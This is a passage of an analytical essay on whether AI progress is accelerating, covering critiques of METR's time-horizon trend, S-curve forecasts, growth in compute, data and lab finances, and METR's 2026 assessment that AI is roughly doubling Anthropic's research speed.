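METR's calculation treats each task's length as exactly known, although it may be an estimate or come from a few human attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with that uncertainty included, which widened the time horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. If the human times were off by as much as one tester typically differs from another, the horizons could move up or down by a factor of 2.3.

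Leaving out failed attempts causes a more predictable error. If three people finish a task in four hours and a fourth gives up after eight, averaging only the successes makes the task look easier than it was. Accounting for failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. However, METR thinks its times are too long because its testers lack the background knowledge of someone who does the job every day. The two errors have opposite effects, and nobody knows how nearly they cancel out.

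The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes twice as long as METR assumes, every model's horizon doubles, which raises the whole line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler gives the example of METR assigning stronger testers to harder tasks, which he couldn't check without more data from METR. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional, so the published figures would understate both recent models' horizons and the growth rate.

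### Why an S-curve looks like an exponential

Even a reliable doubling time describes only the past. An S-shaped, or logistic, curve begins with nearly exponential growth and ends in a plateau:

*h*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + *e*^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *h* is the horizon, *K* is the ceiling, *r* is the initial growth rate and *t*₀ is the turning point, at which the horizon has reached half the ceiling. Long before the turning point, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters. Dropping it gives

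*h*(*t*) ≈ *K* × *e*^(*r*(*t* − *t*₀))

which is an ordinary exponential. The true curve falls below this approximation by exactly the fraction *h*/*K*, so a model at 3% of the ceiling is only 3% below the exponential. The growth rate falls by the same fraction, to *r*(1 − *h*/*K*).

The table applies this to a curve whose horizon at first doubles every seven months.

| Time from turning point | Share of ceiling reached | Exponential forecast, as a share of the ceiling | Current doubling time |
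|---|---|---|---|
| 35 months before | 3% | 3% | 7.2 months |
| 21 months before | 11% | 13% | 7.9 months |
| 7 months before | 33% | 50% | 10.5 months |
| At the turning point | 50% | 100% | 14 months |
| 7 months after | 67% | 200% | 21 months |
| 21 months after | 89% | 800% | 63 months |

Almost two years before the turning point, the doubling time has lengthened by less than a month, which is too little to detect in a few noisy measurements. The early data also can't determine the ceiling. The approximation depends on *K* and *t*₀ only through the product *K* × *e*^(−*r* × *t*₀), so doubling the ceiling and moving the turning point seven months later gives the same early curve. METR doesn't fit a logistic trend because small changes in the data could produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

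A straight line on a logarithmic chart therefore can't rule out a future plateau. But if progress follows a single S-curve, the growth rate can only fall, so the doubling time should get longer from the start, slowly at first, and reach twice its original value at the turning point.

### The forecast of a turning point in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR had dismissed the S-curve too quickly. They fitted one to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and it put the turning point at 6 June 2025. Their curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

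That comparison strongly favours their curve because they fitted the horizons directly, while METR fitted the logarithms. In squared error, a 10% miss on a 160-minute horizon counts 1,600 times as much as a 10% miss on a 4-minute one. A curve that closely fits the newest few models can therefore score better overall even if it fits the earlier years badly. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair and that they had tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

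Their more interesting argument divides progress into two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base ability × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning ability)

Base ability comes from pretraining and the later training that doesn't involve reasoning. Base ability and reasoning each follow their own S-curve, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning. Because the two parts multiply, their growth rates roughly add, so a new technology can keep total progress going as the gains from an older one run out. Ge and colleagues estimated that base ability passed its turning point on 21 November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026.

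They also proved a general result for a product of several evenly spaced S-curves. At first, all the components grow and progress is exponential. As each one passes its turning point, it contributes less, so the overall growth rate falls in stages, and progress eventually stops unless breakthroughs start new curves. This result depends on each technology having a ceiling, which the data can't confirm while growth is still fast.

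Later measurements contradict the single S-curve. At the curve's turning point, the horizon should be half the ceiling. METR measured a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 in July, which implies a ceiling of very roughly three to four hours. The intervals for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview start above that, at 5.3 and 8.5 hours. METR had also published a result of about five hours for Opus 4.5 in December 2025, before the paper came out, but the paper's 15 models did not include it. The doubling time also shortened, from seven months over the long record to about four and then 3.6, while a single S-curve would lengthen it.

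The two-part forecast did better in principle because the arrival of reasoning can explain why growth sped up. Ge and colleagues expected it to stay close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flatten. METR's original seven-month doubling trend, extended from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reaches only about four hours by that date. Mythos Preview was already well past four hours in the spring, so both forecasts were too low even before they were expected to diverge.

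The expected flattening did not appear in the autumn either. In its November update, METR found that growth was still exponential, and METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". It based that judgment mainly on strong performance in one machine-learning task and on information from Anthropic, so it is less precise than a measured horizon. OpenAI's training loss began to fall steeply in 2026, which also fits poorly with the idea that base ability was past its fastest growth in late 2024.

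None of this shows that growth will stay exponential. Ge and colleagues presented a plateau as a plausible alternative, not a firm prediction, and their warning that continued growth may depend on new breakthroughs is still valid. A plateau with a later turning point and a higher ceiling would fit the new data, but the case for it relies on an expected limit that has not yet affected the measurements. The first good evidence for a plateau would be a sustained increase in the doubling time on tasks hard enough to leave models room to improve.

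### Equal multiples are not equal steps

Both sides of that argument assume that each doubling of the horizon is the same gain in ability. This may be wrong, as may the same assumption about points on the ECI. Lewis (2026) doubts in *General capability* that equal steps on any measure of AI ability represent equal gains.

The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR assumes that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of that relationship from the data, requiring only that longer tasks never become easier on average. Their fuller model also gives each task its own difficulty, since two one-hour tasks can differ greatly, and allows related tasks to be easier or harder as a group.

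The fitted line was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a 3-minute one. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

The researchers tested their curves by predicting results on groups of related tasks that they had left out of the fit. On average, both of their versions beat a standard straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy, though the gains came mostly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of those models' horizons moved outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves were almost the same.

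This weakens comparisons between the GPT-4 era and later years, but it accounts for little of the rapid growth in 2025 and 2026, when leading models were beyond the flat region. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model without converting difficulty into human time. After they rescaled it, the score matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's straight-line method seems to have measured general ability on its tasks quite well, even where the label in minutes was wrong. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart.

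The problem could return with longer tasks. The tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 go up to about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond that. If 300-hour tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 30-hour ones, a modest gain in ability could multiply the horizon by ten and look like a takeoff. If difficulty rises sharply instead, the horizon could almost stop growing while ability keeps improving at the same pace. Plotting each new task's difficulty against how long it takes people would help distinguish these cases from a real change in progress, provided METR can measure that time.

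## Compute, data and money: can the inputs keep growing?

AI could stop improving even if today's methods still worked, because laboratories could run short of chips, training data or money. Large data centres take about two years to build, so signs of such a plateau would probably appear in chip orders and company accounts before they appeared in benchmark scores.

### How fast the inputs have grown

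The table gives estimates from Epoch AI of how fast each input to AI progress has grown, with its ranges in brackets.

| Input | Growth per year | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | 5 times (4 to 6) | Few figures for closed models after early 2025 |
| Cost of those runs | 3.5 times | The same |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | Gains come in spurts, with new generations of chips |
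| Efficiency from better methods and data | About 10 times (2 to 50) | Little data, especially on post-training |
| Reinforcement learning | Unknown | Too little public data on its compute |

The figures for compute, cost and chips are consistent. If spending grows 3.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power as the year before, compute grows 5.2-fold a year.

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 calculations, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's H100, the chip researchers use as a unit of AI compute, can do about 10^15 calculations a second. If training achieves 40% of that, Grok 4 needed about 350 million chip-hours, or ten weeks on 200,000 chips. Todd puts the rental price at about $2 per chip-hour, so the run would cost about $700 million. With costs growing 3.5-fold a year, the largest run two years later would cost about $8.5 billion.

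Part of this growth will be hard to repeat. Longer training runs account for about a third of the increase since 2018, and Epoch AI thinks compute growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Without that third, fivefold growth would become roughly threefold (5^(2/3) is 2.9). Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster or spreading a run over several sites.

A laboratory's largest training run is also a poor guide to whether it leads, and its total compute matters more. Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. The big companies were putting much of their compute into experiments to find the best training recipe before committing to a long run. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than a fifth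 of Grok 4's compute.

### Chips and power

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew roughly sixfold. Growth shows signs of slowing further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which did not yet appear in the company's reported sales in July.

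Sales are growing 2.5-fold a year, which is slower than before but far from a plateau. New chips add to those already running, so total capacity would keep rising even if sales stopped growing. With steady 2.5-fold growth, the last year's chips make up 60% of all computing power ever sold. If yearly sales then stayed flat, the total would rise by 60% the next year and 38% the year after.

Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Running a model depends heavily on memory and communication between chips, as well as on arithmetic. This faster growth also matters for reinforcement learning, because a model spends much of that training stage generating attempts.

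The leading laboratories' computing power has grown faster than the industry's total because they have taken a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025. Because chips also improved, its computing power roughly quadrupled each year, while the world's total tripled in 2025.

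That difference can't last. If the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the total triples, they will use about 80% of the total within five years. If the total grows only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, they will use all of it in about three and a half years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply.

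Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically. But it doesn't expect a "wall", because laboratories could keep improving their models with a fixed amount of compute.

Epoch AI found that high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, were the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025. Memory now accounts for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

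A one-gigawatt data centre, which draws as much power as roughly a million American homes, costs about $38 billion up front. The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 is currently the largest, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other site is larger by then, the doubling time will have lengthened to about eleven months.

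Epoch AI also studied the limits on compute, power and data up to 2030, in work that Google DeepMind commissioned. Epoch AI concluded that each limit could probably be overcome, according to its annual review for 2025 (Epoch AI, 2026).

### How much better data contributes

Epoch AI found published estimates of efficiency gains ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and its own tenfold figure is a best guess. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three similar estimates, of about three- to fourfold a year, measure different things. Two concern the cost of training, while the third concerns the cost of running a finished model, which has fallen mostly because of distillation.

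Some of the gain may come from old inventions that save more compute as training runs grow. Epoch AI describes an experiment comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in runs of 10^15 calculations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 gives a total gain of over 20,000-fold, although runs of that size are far larger than any in the experiment. Laboratories can get these gains only by training larger models, so the gains would stop if compute stopped growing.

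In September 2026, Patel and Han tried to separate the effect of data from that of methods. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe (a network design and its training settings) and a public text dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, with about 9 billion tokens, to the far larger and more carefully filtered UltraFineWeb.

Patel and Han trained new models on combinations of recipes and text collections, using five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 calculations. They couldn't compare the models fairly by loss because the training text varied, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple choice. They then calculated how much less compute the newer recipes and collections needed to match the older ones.

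At the largest budget, the gain between 2019 and 2025 was 12.0-fold from data (1.51 times a year) and 3.7-fold from models (1.24 times a year). Multiplied together, these would make 44-fold, but when Patel and Han changed both at once, the gain was only about 15-fold (1.57 times a year). With the 2025 data already in place, the 2025 model recipe seems to have added only about 25%.

One possible reason is that better data let a run one-twelfth the size match the 2019 result, and a recipe whose savings grow with scale would save less in that smaller run. Patel and Han call the gains from recipe and data mostly independent because their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. That result covers scores at a single budget, so the savings in compute won't necessarily multiply.

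Grok 4 used 50 million times more compute than even the largest runs in the experiment. A controlled experiment of this size can show that better text produces large gains by itself, which is hard to learn from commercial models because they differ in many ways at once. It can't establish the relative contributions of data and methods to leading models. Poor text harms small models more because they have less capacity to spare. Many advances in model design keep huge runs stable or fit them into memory, so they provide little benefit to small runs. The experiment also left out reinforcement learning, synthetic data and material written by paid experts.

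### The supply of text

Better filtering improves a fixed stock of text without adding to it. Under the usual scaling rules, the best number of training tokens grows with the square root of compute, so if compute grows fivefold each year, the number of tokens should grow 2.24 times. Suppose a laboratory has 200 trillion usable tokens and its largest run uses 100 trillion (both figures are invented, since companies rarely publish theirs). To follow those rules, it would need 224 trillion tokens after one year and 500 trillion after two, so it would have to repeat its text, generate more or train a larger model on what it had.

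None of these options is an abrupt stop. By the same rule, a training run of 10^26 calculations needs less than half as much text as one the size of Grok 4's, so text may not yet have limited most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Patel and Han did not test how far synthetic text can extend the supply, and this remains uncertain. Epoch AI's list of projects it wanted to fund in 2026 included one on whether a shortage of data, including material for reinforcement learning, would limit scaling.

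### The limits on reinforcement learning

AI labs could scale up reinforcement learning very fast at first because it started as a small part of training. According to Epoch AI, labs including OpenAI and Anthropic expected in early 2025 to sustain this rate of growth for only one or two years before reaching the limits of their computing infrastructure.

Suppose a laboratory uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning, and that amount grows tenfold every six months while total training compute grows fivefold a year. Reinforcement learning's share would reach 20% after one year and 100% after about a year and a half, leaving no compute for pretraining. From then on, reinforcement learning compute could grow no faster than the total.

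That warning covers the period up to early 2027, and the Epoch Capabilities Index had not slowed by autumn 2026. But OpenAI's delayed pretraining gains arrived that same year and could have hidden a slowdown in reinforcement learning.

Longer tasks also require more compute for each result a model can learn from. If a model works for ten hours and is then graded only pass or fail, it gets one result for the compute that would have produced a hundred on six-minute tasks. It learns little from tasks it always passes or always fails, since training needs some attempts to earn more reward than others. As the model improves, it starts to pass its old tasks every time, so the laboratory has to find harder ones.

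The harder tasks must also have answers that a program can check. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including reinforcement learning environments, the simulated workplaces in which models practise. This spending shows that laboratories can buy more tasks, but not whether supply is keeping up with demand. Existing software is one large source of tasks, because a model can try to rebuild a program and have its version checked against the original. Research plans and management decisions can't be checked this way, so a shortage of tasks would probably slow progress there first.

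### Revenue and commitments

Revenue has grown quickly enough to support much of the spending so far. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to You and Bye (2026) in *An update on AI's most important number*. They note that the two companies' figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms while OpenAI counts only its share. They also calculate that if revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. Either growth will slow by then, or AI will have transformed the economy.

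Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, after growing by 144% in the second quarter, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, mainly because it had to buy expensive compute on short contracts.

Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. If revenue instead doubled every year, cumulative revenue would reach that amount in a little over three years, ignoring all other costs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments.

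The immediate bills are more manageable. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts the amount due within 12 months at $70 billion, about one year's revenue at the current rate. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Epoch AI estimates that the company already spends almost $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, or almost $40 billion a year. The $70 billion is only about 1.75 times that yearly spending, so continuing the recent fourfold growth would take many further purchases.

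OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its revenue also rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). But its adjusted operating loss was even larger, at about $10.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026). The company expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and it depends on investors to cover the costs that its revenue doesn't.

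Lenders have so far been willing to finance the growth in computing power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion of this for computing systems that Anthropic leases. The chip company Broadcom agreed to cover part of any losses on $30 billion, most of which pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion has no guarantee and pays 8.5%.

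Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. But Broadcom and Google, which backs the data centre leases, both profit from selling AI hardware or computing, so a fall in demand could hurt them just as lenders called on their guarantees. The large cloud companies also have less spare cash. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at five of them would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

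### What if compute growth halved?

If training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods and data give a further threefold gain, effective compute grows 15-fold. Halving the growth of training compute on a logarithmic scale reduces it from fivefold to 2.24-fold a year (the square root of 5). This is close to the 2.5-fold growth in chip sales, so the example resembles a future in which training compute can grow only about as fast as chip supply.

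Effective compute used to grow by 0.70 + 0.48 = 1.18 orders of magnitude a year. It now grows by 0.35 + 0.48 = 0.83, which is 30% slower. The table shows results under different assumptions about methods and data.

| Gain from methods and data | Share of that gain that depends on compute growth | Effective compute before | Effective compute after | Slowdown | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
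| 10 times a year | None | 50 times | 22 times | 21% | 11 |
| 3 times a year | None | 15 times | 6.7 times | 30% | 10 |
| 3 times a year | Half | 15 times | 5.1 times | 40% | 8 |
| 3 times a year | All | 15 times | 3.9 times | 50% | 7 |

The last column starts from the recent rate of 14 ECI points a year and assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. Even in the worst case, progress is slightly faster than the 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

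A plateau would require a much larger shock. If training compute stopped growing, a threefold gain from methods and data would still add almost 6 points a year, provided that gain didn't depend on compute growth. Progress would stop if the gain depended entirely on compute growth.

Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved for about a year without much growth in training compute, which suggests that methods and data can advance without larger training runs. But the labs' total compute was still growing quickly, and researchers need it for experiments, so limited compute could slow takeoff. Recent progress therefore doesn't show how fast methods would improve if total compute stopped growing too.

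## Measurements of research speed inside the laboratories

Faster progress in capability is the start of a takeoff only if AI helped cause it. Outsiders can rarely tell, because they don't see unreleased models, the experiments behind the models or how researchers spent their time. From August to October 2026, METR investigated the cause inside Anthropic. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

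### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. The work occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a longer list from METR that includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL), and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

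METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR relied on records and interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

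METR's earlier tests of finished models could not have measured research speed inside the laboratories. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the results were consistent with progress roughly on trend. But the tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on the model's abilities, and one model's score is weak evidence of how quickly its makers are working. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. On an open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

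The main estimate in November is that Anthropic has probably improved its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. According to Brinsa, most, but not all, of the staff who worked on the assessment shared the main judgment.

Most of the public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR could put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones by using the date most Anthropic employees gained access to them. The fitted line rises by about 29 points a year after October 2025, compared with about 15 before, so Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled.

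Anthropic's April estimate, which placed a trend break at Claude Opus 4.5, was almost the same at 28.8 points a year, but it used very few models. The estimate has barely changed with another half-year of data, including internal models, so Claude Mythos Preview was not simply a fluke followed by a return to the old pace.

The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how one analyses the scores.

| Analysis of the scores | Later growth compared with earlier growth |
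|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Earlier estimate, before the newest internal models | About 1.7 times |
| One jump at Mythos, then a new slope | 1.63 times |
| The same, with the new slope starting ten weeks later | 1.69 times |

METR suggests two possible reasons why the figure falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other developers. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a worse guide to ability. METR also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and that the link between these scores and broader ability is uncertain.

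### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If the 80% applies to the increase above the old rate, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

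Readers can't check this attribution because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. It did so to protect details "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

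Some of the researchers METR interviewed pointed to causes of the acceleration other than AI. One Anthropic researcher said the best explanation was a factor unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted. Of the eleven researchers METR quotes, two mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". If AI caused most of the acceleration, it must have done so mainly by helping people work faster.

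*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the most important finding for anyone expecting a takeoff, but it is one of the hardest to assess from outside because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

The attribution may be flawed because it does not account for growth in the compute that researchers use for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth only in *training* compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers have become faster has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute, since untested ideas are of little use. Tadepalli calculates that counting this extra compute would bring AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

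He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Suppose AI doubles the effective labour of Anthropic's researchers and the company also doubles their experimental compute, both relative to the old trends. Progress then doubles, and labour contributes 55% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) and compute 45%. Multiplying METR's 80% by 55% gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's result.

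He reasons from Anthropic's incentives, so his argument needs figures on how the company's research compute actually grew. Even if AI caused the extra spending by making researchers faster, the need for that spending matters for takeoff, because a feedback loop that needs more chips at every step can run only as fast as Anthropic can obtain them.

### A delayed gain from reinforcement learning

nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 came from large-scale RL, as OpenAI's had in 2024, and not from coding agents. If agents had doubled the speed of a field that reasoning models had already sped up twofold, the industry's best scores should now be rising about four times as fast as before 2024. They are not. Each company sped up only once, at a different time, then took the lead and set the pace for the industry.

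If OpenAI's models already had the gain from RL during METR's earlier period, including them raises the earlier rate and makes the later acceleration smaller, which would explain METR's figure of 1.4.

OpenAI's public scores also fit nostalgebraist's account. OpenAI gained 11.5 ECI points a year between o1 and GPT-5, and 12 a year between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July 2026. If coding agents were doubling the speed of research at any leading laboratory that used them heavily, OpenAI should have sped up a second time by then. GPT-6 Astra's larger gain in September could be the start of that second speed-up, but it came out less than two months after GPT-5.6 Sol, and the two models' scores are too uncertain to tell.

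Anthropic's pretraining loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, which is weak evidence the other way. A delayed gain from RL would not explain the faster fall, because RL comes after pretraining, but ordinary improvements in methods or data could.

METR's finding about training compute is weaker evidence against nostalgebraist's view than it may appear, because a laboratory can move compute from pretraining to RL without making its total grow faster. The amount of RL compute used for each Claude model would be much better evidence. If scores began to climb when Anthropic greatly expanded RL, and climbed most in the models that received the most RL, nostalgebraist would probably be right. METR saw data on RL and on the compute used in each part of training, but the public doesn't have the data to make this comparison.

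The two accounts also differ about what comes next. Anthropic's slope should hold steady at its new level, or flatten once the gain runs out, if the cause is a one-off gain in methods, but it should keep getting steeper as the assistants improve if the cause is AI assistance. Anthropic could test the role of AI more directly by restricting randomly chosen research teams to a year-old model for a few months and comparing their results with those of other teams. The company would have to accept slower work from the restricted teams, and some researchers might refuse to take part.

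### A jump at Mythos

Fitting a straight line can also make a sudden rise look like faster continuous progress. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a sudden rise when Anthropic introduced the Mythos line of models and a separate slope afterwards. The later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if it started ten weeks later to give researchers time to make good use of Mythos. Both ratios are below METR's 1.9 because they exclude the sudden rise from the slope.

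From the public models alone, one could argue that there was a jump but no lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule this out, because they continue to climb at the faster rate. dprkay also accepts that a jump alone doesn't fit.

Public scores since then support a change of slope. Anthropic gained 27 ECI points a year between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.2, which both came after the supposed jump. Even if the measured gap is three points too large, the rate would still be about 20 points a year, well above Anthropic's old rate of roughly 15, which was measured on the company's own, similar scale.

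dprkay suggests a possible explanation for a jump without unusually fast growth in training compute. Mythos Preview may have used about as much compute as the trend would predict, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 used much less. Mythos Preview would then stand out partly because Anthropic had limited the compute for the other two models. Published compute figures for each model would settle this, as would a longer series of scores from models of the same size.

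dprkay's own hypothesis is that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. On a logarithmic scale that would be an upward curve, as in a self-reinforcing acceleration, but the scores are too noisy to distinguish it from a single bend.

### What staff report

People inside the laboratories give much larger figures than METR's. Some of the difference arises because the figures describe different things.

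| Figure for Anthropic | What it describes |
|---|---|
| About 12 times | Informal staff reports of their uplift from internal models, autumn 2026 |
| 8 times | Code merged per engineer, second quarter of 2026, compared with the years before 2025 |
| 4 times | Productivity gain from Mythos Preview in a staff survey |
| 2.8 times | A researcher's total output, as implied by the eightfold growth in code |
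| 1.9 times | Growth in AECI scores |

The twelvefold figure comes from Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. It refers to labour uplift, which is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they now do with it. Cotra thinks doubling the pace of progress requires an uplift of roughly twelve, because researchers are only one of the inputs. An employee who finishes four times as many small tasks may have an uplift far below four if most of those tasks weren't worth doing before.

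In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research doubts that the survey captured labour uplift in this sense. It asks Anthropic to state, using a precise definition, what senior people such as Jared Kaplan believe the true figure is. Redwood says Anthropic could reasonably leave out its surveys if it thinks they reveal little. Redwood would prefer an outside group to interview employees, managers and leaders.

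The claim is hard to take literally under Greenblatt's formula, which implies that a fourfold increase in effective labour would make software progress 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55), even with no extra compute. But when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it also said that AI's contribution was well short of doubling its overall progress. The formula may be wrong, but staff were more likely describing something other than labour uplift.

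METR had earlier criticised a survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 Risk Report to argue that its models were not close to automating research. METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence. Surveys of this kind can therefore understate AI's contribution as well as overstate it.

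Developers can be wrong about whether AI speeds up their work. In METR's randomised trial of early 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The tools have improved so much since then that the measured slowdown is out of date. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 to measure the change, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that it gave an unreliable signal. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Those who did take part probably benefited less from AI, so the trial would underestimate the average gain. Cutting pay from $150 an hour to $50 may also have changed who signed up. METR also couldn't reliably measure the time per task for people who ran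 several agents at once.

Trials like this work best when people are still willing to work without AI, which is also when AI is least useful. METR's early trial remains good evidence that self-reports can be badly wrong, but no comparable trial has measured how wrong they are in late 2026.

### What staff produce

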